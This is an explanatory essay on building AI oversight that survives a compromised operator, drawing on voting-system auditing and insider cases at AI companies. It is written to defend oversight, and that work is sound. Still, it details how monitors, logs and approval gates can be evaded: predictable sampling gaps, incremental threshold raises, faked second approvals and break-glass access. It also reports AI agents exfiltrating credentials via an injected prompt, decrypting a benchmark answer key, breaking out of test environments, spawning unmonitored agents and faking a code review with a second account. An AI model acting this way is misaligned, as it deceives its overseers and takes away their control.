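# Designing AI oversight infrastructure that stays correct when its own operator is compromised

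## What it takes for oversight to survive a compromised operator

AI oversight infrastructure is the system a company that builds AI models uses to monitor those models and the people who work on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, describes its job as monitoring an AI system in use, detecting risks or failures, and intervening when necessary, using tools such as dashboards, warning systems and audit logs. The people who run these tools include the engineer who sets the monitor's thresholds and the administrator who has the password to the log server, and either of them can usually switch the oversight off. If one of them turns disloyal or has a password stolen, the oversight may still appear to work when it no longer checks anything.

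An *oversight component* is a monitor, audit log, evaluation pipeline or approval gate used to check AI systems or the people who build them. Its *operator* is the person, team, account or AI agent that runs and can configure it. A *compromised operator* is one that acts against the component's purpose through disloyalty, coercion, stolen credentials or misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend).

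A lab might have four oversight components. An agent monitor, usually an AI model itself, reviews what the lab's coding agents do and raises alerts. An audit log records who did what on the lab's systems, including every change to the monitor. An evaluation pipeline tests each new model and reports scores. A release gate allows a model's release to customers only if the scores stay within the lab's written limits and the named approvers sign. The approvers rely on the scores, and anyone who later investigates a bad release relies on the log, so false information from one component can lead to wrong decisions elsewhere.

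### Who the compromised operator might be

Disloyal employees are the oldest case of a compromised operator, and AI companies have had some. An honest employee can also act under threat, be fooled, or have an account stolen, in which case the log records the thief's actions under the employee's name. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude's coding tool. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude, following its user's instructions, did so in 24 of 25 runs, although the employee was loyal.

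AI agents now have enough access to count as operators. Anthropic writes that it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude also writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's production systems. Monitors and logging scripts are also code, so an agent with administrator rights can end up maintaining the software that monitors it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from models that reason strategically, calls this risk "oversight disabling" and compares it to an employee who turns off the security cameras before committing fraud. Its warning signs include a suggestion to drop safety checks as an optimisation, which a busy engineer might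 well accept.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives better evidence than a taxonomy, which shows only that a compromise is conceivable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how each company monitored its own models. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. The report is a careful outside judgement but less than an audit, because the companies could redact non-public information and withdraw without public notice.

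At the top sits the chief executive, who may never touch a server but can tell every other operator what to do.

These cases differ morally and legally, but they pose nearly the same problem for a designer, who has to consider how much the operator can do, whatever the reason for doing it. This includes honest mistakes.

### Software independence

Election engineers faced this problem first. After 2002, many US jurisdictions bought voting machines that recorded and counted votes only in software, with no paper record. A bug or malicious change could alter the result without a trace, and nobody could realistically prove such complex software correct. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a standard that does not require such a proof. They call a voting system *software-independent* if no undetected bug or change in its software can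 cause an undetectable change in the result.

*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) describes a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace any of the software and wants to rig an election without fear of detection. The adversary can do this with a paperless machine, but not with an optical scanner that reads paper ballots, because a hand count would reveal any misreporting. Electronic poll books, which record who has turned up to vote, fail the test if they keep no paper record of their own, because nothing else shows how many people used the scanners. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He treats the adversary partly as a stand-in for the limits of ordinary programming and testing, so the same design guards against both sabotage and bugs.

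*SOBA* (2011), a proposal for auditing elections ballot by ballot, notes that software independence generalises to independence from hardware and from election personnel. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) define the idea formally in *A Declaration of Software Independence*. They write P[S] for the whole voting system, where S is the part that nobody wants to have to trust, and let an adversary replace S with any S′. The stronger of their basic definitions requires that, for every S′ and every run of P[S′], either the honest system P[S] could have produced the same result or an audit of that run returns "false". The weaker version requires only that some run of the altered system would fail the audit, so tampering can go undetected. S can include people and procedures as well as programs. In an AI lab, S could be everything that one operator can configure. The stronger definition would then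 require that, whatever the operator does, either the outcome is still right or somebody else can show that it is wrong.

The definition depends on a stated set of audits, which Jamroga and colleagues insist must be legal and affordable, so an audit that the lab's lawyers would never permit does not count. They also distinguish a system that people *can* verify from an election that somebody *has* verified. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that software independence specifies what election officials should not have to trust, but not which evidence they should trust instead. Replacing a bad machine with a paper trail does not help if boxes of ballots are missing.

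Some features of elections carry over badly to AI oversight. Voters know how they voted and can compare that with the paper. Nobody at an AI lab has first-hand knowledge of what ten thousand agents did overnight, so the second record has to be built deliberately. An election also has a correct outcome. Rivest leaves out of scope a machine that nudges voters by showing one name slightly brighter, because the correct outcome is undefined until the voter has chosen. In AI oversight, whether a score exceeded a written limit has a definite answer, but whether an agent's behaviour looked suspicious often does not. The method should therefore work better for logs and gates than for a monitor's judgement.

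His objection to testing, however, applies strongly to AI. Trial runs of a voting machine on election day prove little if the malicious code can detect that it is in a trial. Anthropic reports that Claude has spontaneously identified the benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key.

### Prevented, detected, and still able to work

Protection against a compromised operator comes in two grades, prevention and detection. An outcome is *prevented* if the operator cannot bring it about at all, as when the release gate needs a second person's approval. It is *detected* if the operator can bring it about but leaves evidence that someone else holds. Someone else must hold the evidence because the operator could destroy its own copy. Software independence is a standard of detection. Its strong form adds recovery, which means officials can correct the result without rerunning the election.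 Labs often cannot recover in this way. They cannot call back model weights once a stranger has a copy, for example, so detecting the theft comes too late. Rivest points out that detection also deters people who can be identified and held to account, but it is unclear how far this applies to an AI agent, which has no job or liberty to lose.

A safeguard's grade always applies to a particular operator. After several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which its models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This counts as prevention against the agent, to the extent that the classifier recognises the attempt, but it may be no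 protection against someone who can edit the classifier.

Oversight can also fail without a malicious operator. The Next Web reports that a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons on Anthropic's human feedback platforms and the logging of flagged traffic. This lasted eleven months and covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts survived, and a later review of them found no clearly concerning misuse. But anyone able to set the flag deliberately would have had the same eleven months without those classifiers or logs.

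A component *fails closed* if the work stops whenever the check on it is missing or silent. Here the work carried on, which engineers call failing open. Failing closed would prevent this, but it would also let anyone who can silence the monitor halt the lab. Oversight therefore needs *availability* as well as prevention and detection: it must let legitimate work proceed, and no single party should be able to stop that work at will. Jamroga and colleagues noticed that the original definition of software independence, taken literally, sets no penalty for false alarms and so admits a voting system that rejects every result; it would also admit a release gate that never opens.

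Halts are disruptive even when a company chooses them. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the incidents, and a saboteur who could cause such a pause at will could do serious harm. False alarms do slower damage. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Its coding tool once asked users to approve each risky step, and they approved about 93% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also concluded that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts.

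Prevention can conflict with availability. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran the whole agent inside a sealed virtual machine. No component outside had the authority to grant it an exception, so an attacker had no such authority to bribe or trick. But any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic judged the loss of security minimal.

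### Some terms from cryptography and security engineering

A *hash* is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. An outsider who keeps only the 32-byte hash of a log can therefore tell later whether anyone has altered the log, even if it is many gigabytes long.

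A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can verify that the private key was used to sign that exact message. A valid signature does not show that the message is true or that the key's rightful owner signed it.

A *commitment* fixes a statement before anyone sees it. The lab might hash its release limits together with a long random string and publish the hash. When it later reveals the limits and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the limits have not changed. The random string stops outsiders from working out the limits early by hashing likely guesses.

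A compromised operator is a *Byzantine fault*, meaning a fault in which a part may do anything, including giving one answer to the safety team and another to the auditor. Most reliability engineering assumes that a broken part stops, so a spare copy that protects against crashes may not help against a compromised operator.

The *trusted computing base* is the set of hardware, software and, in a wider sense, people whose misbehaviour could break a guarantee. No design can eliminate it. Even Jamroga and colleagues assume that the auditing software is sound, reasoning that anyone who doubts it could write their own version from its public description. The designer aims for a base that is small enough to inspect and has no part that one party can corrupt alone.

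### What random checks can catch

Nobody can examine every record by hand, so audits rest on samples. Suppose a compromised operator has tampered with a fraction *q* of a large set of cases, and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. One pick misses the tampering with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The auditor therefore finds at least one altered case with probability

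1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the operator has tampered with 10% of the cases, 29 random checks will catch at least one of them with about 95% probability, whether the set has ten thousand cases or ten million. Sampling can therefore detect widespread fraud with few checks, but it is unlikely to catch a single decisive edit. If the operator alters one record in a set of ten thousand, 29 checks will miss it 99.7% of the time.

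The formula also works for a monitor that reads a random share of the traffic. Let *q* be the share it reads and *n* the number of bad actions an agent takes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the rates that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. One of its monitors read 25% of the potentially impactful steps that agents took through the most common coding tools, and the company sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If an agent took ten bad actions in the first stream, the monitor would have a 94% chance of reading at least one. In the second stream, the chance would be 2%. Other monitors overlapped with these, so the true odds in the second stream were better than 2%, though a monitor can also read a bad action and fail to recognise it. Researchers then reviewed about 50 of the flagged cases a week by hand.

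These calculations hold only if the operator can neither predict nor influence which records are sampled. Anthropic conceded that the gaps in its coverage "could in principle be predicted by a sufficiently situationally aware AI". If the operator also controls the records, it should commit to the full set before somebody else draws the sample. An operator who draws the sample, or who can still edit a record after learning that it was sampled, will pass every time.

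### Five questions to put to each component

For every oversight component, ask who can configure it, who can write to it, who can delete from it, who holds its key and who receives its alerts. The key is whatever secret makes the component's output count as genuine, such as the one that signs the log or authorises a release. Here are the answers for the imaginary lab, if it grew up in the ordinary way with nobody thinking about compromised operators:

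| Component | Configures | Writes | Deletes | Holds the key | Receives alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent monitor | Platform administrator | Coding agents, through their transcripts | Platform administrator | Platform administrator | Safety team |
| Audit log | Platform administrator | All internal services | Platform administrator | Platform administrator | Platform administrator |
| Evaluation pipeline | Evaluation lead | Evaluation team | Evaluation lead | Platform administrator | Evaluation lead |
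| Release gate | Chief executive | Named approvers | Platform administrator | Platform administrator | Chief executive |

Anyone who can settle the outcome alone is a single point of compromise, and this lab has three: the platform administrator, the evaluation lead and the chief executive. The administrator can exempt an agent from monitoring, delete the log entry that records the exemption and re-sign the log. The safety team still receives the monitor's alerts, but it cannot tell a silenced monitor from one that has nothing to report. The evaluation lead has no control over the servers but can mislead the approvers by changing one score. The chief executive can change the limit that the score is compared with.

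Finding everyone who can configure the oversight system takes some digging, because the list includes anyone who can grant that right and anyone who writes the instructions under which agents start. In one incident that Zvi summarises from Anthropic's report, an employee who would not have appeared on any list of administrators gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody monitored this employee's AI use. The agent launched further agents, which ran unmonitored and without asking permission because of old instructions. The company noticed only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

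Approvals must also come from separate parties, which separate accounts don't guarantee. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the same document, describes how an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The agent hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change, so that two contributors appeared to have agreed.

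## Insider cases at AI companies and what they changed

In at least six publicly known cases, an employee or intern at a company developing AI took, changed or destroyed something without permission, or is accused of doing so. Two cases concern theft of information, and the other four concern tampering. Only the tampering cases test whether an outcome stays correct when an insider turns against the company, because theft harms the company without changing what its systems do.

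More of the cases on this short list involve tampering than theft, but none of the six insiders has been publicly accused of altering a monitor, an audit log or an evaluation score. The closest case is a May 2025 change to xAI's chatbot that bypassed a code review.

### Recordings and documents

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge is unproven, and he entered no plea at his first court appearance. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, and the company concluded it had been there for about two days. The engineer, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, was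 not authorised to enter the room or join meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The company also said it had no indication that the accused employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October. The material released by mid-October did not allege a motive or direction by a foreign government, and did not reveal what the encrypted recorder had captured.

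Officials have presented the case as counterintelligence, but the charge is narrower. The judge who ordered the engineer's release on bail in November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). By 3 December he was free on a $1 million bond and prosecutors were asking the court to return him to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

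Locked doors and regular searches protect against a microphone in a meeting room. Agent monitors, audit logs, evaluation pipelines and release gates don't cover that threat, so none of them would have made a difference here. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. But this engineer already lacked permission to use the room, so a stricter rule would help only if something enforced it.

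The investigation illustrates why someone other than the suspect should hold the evidence. Closed-circuit footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates before staff found the recorder. An engineer on the product team presumably could not edit that footage, but a security manager who ran the cameras might have been able to, which could have made the recorder much harder to trace.

The Google case is larger and has gone further in court. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a software engineer uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. During those months he was in talks for a senior job at one Chinese technology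 company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence did not show that the engineer intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge later sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. The engineer is also appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer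 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Intent decided the espionage charges, but it matters little to a designer because the same pages left Google either way. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement of the verdict how Google discovered the copying, but the dates show that the engineer still had his job and his copy about eight months after the last upload. If any system flagged the uploads as they happened, nobody acted on the warning in time to prevent the download.

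A tamper-proof audit log would probably not have changed this result. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the engineer could edit Google's logs, so the weakness was more likely in who read them and how soon. Blocking bulk uploads to personal accounts could have stopped the copying by that route. Google could also have required a colleague's approval for every confidential document, but that would have slowed every engineer who needed the same designs for work.

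The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for about eleven months, and a careful thief would presumably have done better. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years, but the engineer received one year in all. The sentence affects deterrence, which is much of what detection offers once the documents are gone.

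### Training runs, prompts and deleted data

The ByteDance case is the only one of the six in which the alleged target was model training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and sued him later that year, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. It alleged that he had tampered with code in an internal model-training project in June and July. TechNode (2024) reports that the company attributed the tampering to his dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. These are one party's claims in a civil suit.

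Accounts of the damage differ. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media suggested that the intern had significantly harmed ByteDance's large language model, the South China Morning Post reports. ByteDance publicly confirmed his dismissal only after these posts, saying he had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the alleged interference as a deliberate attack on the company's training infrastructure. ByteDance says the interference affected one research project and no official ones. If so, the separation between research and production systems may have limited the harm more than any monitor did.

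Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. If the project had kept a record that the intern could not alter, showing which code each run used and who had approved it, the team could have compared the code that ran with the last approved version after the first suspicious failure. Any unexplained difference would have exposed the tampering, perhaps weeks earlier. Requiring a second person to approve each change could have prevented it, though research code changes so often that teams might find this rule burdensome. Both measures would work only if the tampering went through the code they covered.

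The two cases at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took less technical skill and reached a far larger audience. Both involved the *system prompt* of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives along with each user's question. Whoever edits the system prompt can change answers for everyone at once.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the company's explanation that an employee had pushed the change without asking for confirmation, believing it would help. An xAI co-founder said that Musk was not involved and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. The co-founder also argued that the system was working as it should, since users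 could read the prompt.

The co-founder was right in the sense that outsiders detected the change, because the employee did not control what they could see. But nothing had prevented the employee from making it. A simple fix would have been to have the servers reject any prompt that a second person had not approved.

Three months later, early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, to replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat reproduces a statement in which xAI acknowledged that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented the company's existing code review for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change by the evening of 15 May.

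This is the clearest public example of an insider defeating an approval gate at an AI company. A review is effective only if the live system rejects any change that skipped it. To enforce this, reviewers could sign each approved prompt with a key that the person making the change does not hold, and the servers could reject any prompt without a valid signature. That would have stopped an employee who could edit prompts but not reconfigure the servers, though not an administrator who could switch off the signature check.

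xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the change had passed its review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an ordinary engineer found a gap or someone senior used a legitimate override, and these call for different repairs. Grok produced replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of its own tampering is poor evidence, since the person who controls the prompt can also shape the account.

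xAI announced several changes. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. This makes a published edit easy to spot, but xAI itself posts the text, and readers cannot confirm from the page alone that the live chatbot uses it. The company also promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Only this measure aimed at prevention, and xAI gave no details of how the checks would work. Finally, it set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Such a team can shorten an incident like the one in May, but it is unlikely to notice a prompt that makes answers only slightly more favourable to one side.

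The lack of an earlier public record also made the extent of the damage harder to judge. Grok afterwards questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the 14 May change was responsible. The company later said that it was. If someone outside xAI had kept a dated history of the prompts in use, others could have checked that explanation against them.

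In another case, which came to light in 2026, an algorithm engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of a company's AI models and training data to free server space for personal use, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. The loss crippled the company's AI research and development. A court sentenced the engineer to prison and ordered the payment of damages. The database's summary is AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable.

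An audit log that the engineer could not tamper with would have shown who deleted the files, but it would not have brought them back. Backups under a different administrator would have allowed the company to restore them, and a waiting period before large deletions took effect could have prevented the loss. Someone who can delete training data to free up space may also be able to delete evaluation records. The reported motive was mundane, which suggests that designers should also plan for insiders who are not hostile to the company.

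### Cases that nobody has found

All four tampering cases had effects that were hard to miss. Grok's prompt was visible in February and its replies were strange in May, the Beijing deletion halted projects, and ByteDance alleges that its intern disrupted a training project. A quiet alteration has no such effects. If someone raised a model's safety score by two points to keep it within a release limit, the model would ship and the score would look ordinary. The known cases are only the ones that somebody noticed and made public, so they may look little like the rest (a *selection effect*).

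There could be many cases of evaluation tampering that never became public. Suppose, for illustration, that each act had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. If there had been thirteen independent acts, the chance that none became public would be 0.95^13, or about 51%. The absence of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an evaluation, although it is also what we would expect if nobody had.

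The known durations of insider tampering are misleading for a similar reason. Tampering that began in mid-2026 can be on record by December only if someone discovered it within months. If it takes three years to find, it will not appear until 2029. Recent known cases will therefore be shorter on average than insider tampering as a whole, and a company that kept its logs only long enough to cover those cases could lose the evidence of tampering that takes longer to discover.

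Companies also influence how many cases come to light. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed the dismissal publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. Discovery also depends partly on how many people a company employs to look for cases. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI dismissed members of its insider risk team, which works to keep model weights and other software secrets inside the company. OpenAI confirmed the changes. If reported cases fell after such a cut, it would be hard to tell whether there were fewer incidents or the smaller team was missing more of them.

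These biases make the six cases a poor guide to how often insiders tamper with AI systems. They are more useful for testing particular designs, because a safeguard that would have failed against a known, clumsy insider is unlikely to stop a careful one.

### The six cases in brief

| Case | Access held | Taken or altered | How long | How it came to light | Legal status | What could have changed the result |
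|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Engineer, with no authority to use the room | Allegedly, conversations; contents of the recorder not public | About two days for the first device | Staff found the device | Charged; no plea at first appearance | Physical security; no AI oversight component |
| Google documents, 2022–2023 | Software engineer with internal access | Over two thousand pages on AI hardware and software | About eleven months of copying | Not explained in the verdict announcement | Theft conviction and 12-month sentence; both sides appealing | Blocked uploads, or prompt reading of the logs |
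| ByteDance training, 2024 | Intern on a research project | Allegedly, training code | June and July | Company acted in August; public rumours in October | Civil suit | Protected record of the code behind each run; second approval |
| Grok prompt, February 2025 | Employee able to change the prompt alone | Instructions on which sources to ignore | Brief | Users read the visible prompt | No charge reported | Second approval enforced by the servers |
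| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Unnamed person able to bypass review | Instructions on a political topic | Under two days | Strange public replies | No charge reported | Servers that reject unsigned prompts, unless the person controlled them |
| Beijing deletion, reported 2026 | Algorithm engineer able to delete shared data | 89 terabytes of models and training data | Immediate loss | AI projects halted | Prison sentence and damages | Backups under another administrator; delayed deletion |

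## Separation of duties and two-person approval

The xAI employee who changed Grok's instructions in February 2025 didn't need anyone else's approval. Requiring a second person to approve is an old remedy for this, and banks used it long before they had computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as *separation of privilege*, one of eight design principles for computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one because the owner can give the keys to different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. This protects against a key holder who makes a mistake or is tricked, as well as a disloyal one. Their examples are safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

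In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, applied a similar idea from bookkeeping to computer security. Military computer security at the time focused mostly on who could read secrets, but businesses mostly need their records to be right. Clark and Wilson proposed that employees should change important records only through approved programs, which keep the records consistent and log each change, and that no employee should carry out every step of a transaction. In a purchase, one employee might order the goods, another record their arrival and a third authorise payment. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, documented in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

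Separation of duties works in the purchasing example partly because each employee sees something different. The warehouse clerk knows whether the goods arrived, whatever the buyer's paperwork shows. A second signature from someone who had seen only the paperwork would add much less.

A company can separate duties in two ways. Under *static separation*, people who can propose changes to the monitor can never approve any. Under *dynamic separation*, people can do both but can't approve their own changes, so two engineers can approve each other's. Static separation is easy to check, since an auditor only has to compare two lists of names. Dynamic separation suits a small team better, but the system has to record who proposed each change, and two friends can start approving each other's changes without reading them.

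Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from real commercial use that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce by themselves. They also examine a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced a sensible separation of duty but broke Clark and Wilson's rules, so a control can break those rules and still be sound.

### Raising an alert threshold, step by step

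Suppose the imaginary lab's agent monitor gives every action by a coding agent a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and alerts the safety team at 70 or above. The platform administrator asks to raise the threshold to 85, citing false alarms. The request would look the same whether it was reasonable or the first step in hiding sabotage.

The administrator first writes a proposal containing the exact new configuration file, the file it will replace, the reason for the change and the date the change will end. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term *prescript* for a rule that requires a step like this before access, to make room for human judgement and discourage abuse.

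A reviewer on the safety team, who does not report to the administrator, then examines the proposal. Like the warehouse clerk, the reviewer should look at evidence that the administrator did not supply, in this case by applying the new threshold to last month's scores and reading a random sample of the alerts that would have disappeared. This small sample would probably show whether many of those alerts were real, but it could easily miss a single real one.

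Both people then sign the same hash, which covers the whole proposal and a new serial number. Only a deployment program can write to the monitor, and it first recomputes the hash from the file it is about to install. It also checks that the two signatures belong to different people, one from the list of proposers and one from the list of reviewers, that the serial number is unused, and that the monitor still has the old file named in the proposal. If any check fails, the threshold stays at 70. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusal as the default because a mistake then tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice.

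The approval has two time limits. The signatures expire if nobody deploys the change within a day, which prevents anyone from saving an approval for a more useful moment. The threshold returns to 70 after two weeks unless both people sign again. A similar limit could have shortened the eleven months when one flag disabled some of Anthropic's classifiers and logging.

### How the second person drops out

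If the reviewer approves only a ticket that reads "reduce false alarms", the administrator can set the monitor's alert threshold to 99 out of 100. The reviewer's signature therefore has to cover both the new configuration file and the one it replaces, because the effect of a setting depends on the rest of the configuration. If someone changed the monitor's scale to run from 0 to 10, an unused approval for a threshold of 85 would stop all alerts. Even exact approvals can add up to a change that nobody would have approved at once. An administrator could raise the threshold from 70 to 85 in five steps of three points, so each proposal should also show the total change since the last full review.

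If one of the two people manages the other, the manager can control both signatures. A reviewer who works for the proposer may be afraid to refuse, and a manager who wants a threshold raised can tell a subordinate to propose it and then approve the proposal. Choosing reviewers from another department avoids this unless someone manages both people. The chief executive is above everyone else in the company, so two-person approval inside the company is a weak protection against the chief executive.

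Two people can also collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing participants at random, so that colluders could work together only by luck. If one of eight eligible reviewers is the administrator's accomplice, a random draw picks the accomplice one time in eight. But an administrator who can withdraw and resubmit a proposal will get the accomplice after eight attempts on average. Withdrawn proposals should therefore stay visible and keep their original reviewer.

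Emergency access may be the easiest way around two-person approval. Security experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warned that even a system with several layers of defence may give a few people in operations or the legal department "break glass" access, such as access to every encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses so many defences at once and some of the people who hold it know little about technology. An attacker could also cause an emergency to use this access.

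A lab can reduce the risk by letting one person act alone only to make the system safer. Anyone on duty could lower the alert threshold, since the worst result would be a night of extra alerts, but raising it would always take two people. Pausing the agents is harder to classify because it stops legitimate work. One person could pause them for up to an hour, with an automatic alert to someone in another department, but a second person would have to confirm any longer pause. These rules require a second reviewer on call at all hours. For its highest security level, RAND goes further and rules out any alternative way to recover a key, which means accepting that a lost key is lost permanently.

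### Who administers the approval system

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara can get access to a file. Checking O'Hara's own permission is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the permissions, or change who can change them, and so on up the chain.

The platform administrator in the example cannot edit the monitor directly. But if the same administrator also runs the approval system, they could fake the second approval by adding a second account to the list of reviewers, resetting a reviewer's password and approving the change as that reviewer, or replacing the program that checks signatures. The records would then show two approvals, and the safety team would trust the change more than if there had been no approval system.

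Clark and Wilson's model closes part of this gap by barring anyone who certifies a program, or decides who may use it, from also running it. In the lab, the person who keeps the list of reviewers could not propose or approve changes to the monitor. This person could still add an accomplice to the list, so changes to it also need two approvals from people already on it, as do password resets and changes to the program that checks signatures. For sensitive code, RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval, whether through a "force submit" feature, by editing files directly or by exploiting a known flaw.

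Somebody can still log in to the underlying server with full rights, or remove its disks. The lab can require two people for those actions too, or protect the deployment step with a key that no single person holds. It also needs more reviewers than the minimum. If only two people are on the list and one leaves the company, nobody can approve a replacement.

### Tired reviewers and AI reviewers

Two-person approval depends on the second person reading the proposal. But Anthropic found with its coding tool that people pay less attention as requests mount. An attacker can also wear people down on purpose. In 2022 an intruder with a stolen password repeatedly tried to log in to Uber's systems. Each attempt sent an approval request to a contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one. RAND lists the breach as an example of social engineering. A login prompt takes less thought than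 a configuration change, but a tired reviewer can treat both the same way.

Repetition helps an attacker even if the reviewer never gets tired. Suppose a reviewer rejects 95% of harmful proposals and judges each one independently. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Refusals should therefore count against later attempts, and several in a row should alert somebody.

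The lab could measure its reviewers' attention by planting harmful proposals among the real ones. RAND recommends a similar exercise for phishing, in which the security team sends employees fake attacks to find those who need training. The deployment program would have to reject a planted proposal even if a reviewer signed it. The lab could also ask for fewer approvals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to research code. Only tested and signed code may run beside the most sensitive model weights, but experiments written by AI can run without full human review on confined machines elsewhere.

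An AI reviewer would not get bored, and labs whose agents already write most of their code have an obvious reason to use one. But if two instances of the same model propose and review a change, they are likely to share many blind spots because they have the same weights. If training has given the model a hidden aim, both instances may have it. They also read the same files. Thiergart and colleagues warn of malicious code designed to compromise AI code reviewers, and text that misleads the proposing instance could mislead the reviewing one too. The same administrator may also write the instructions for both.

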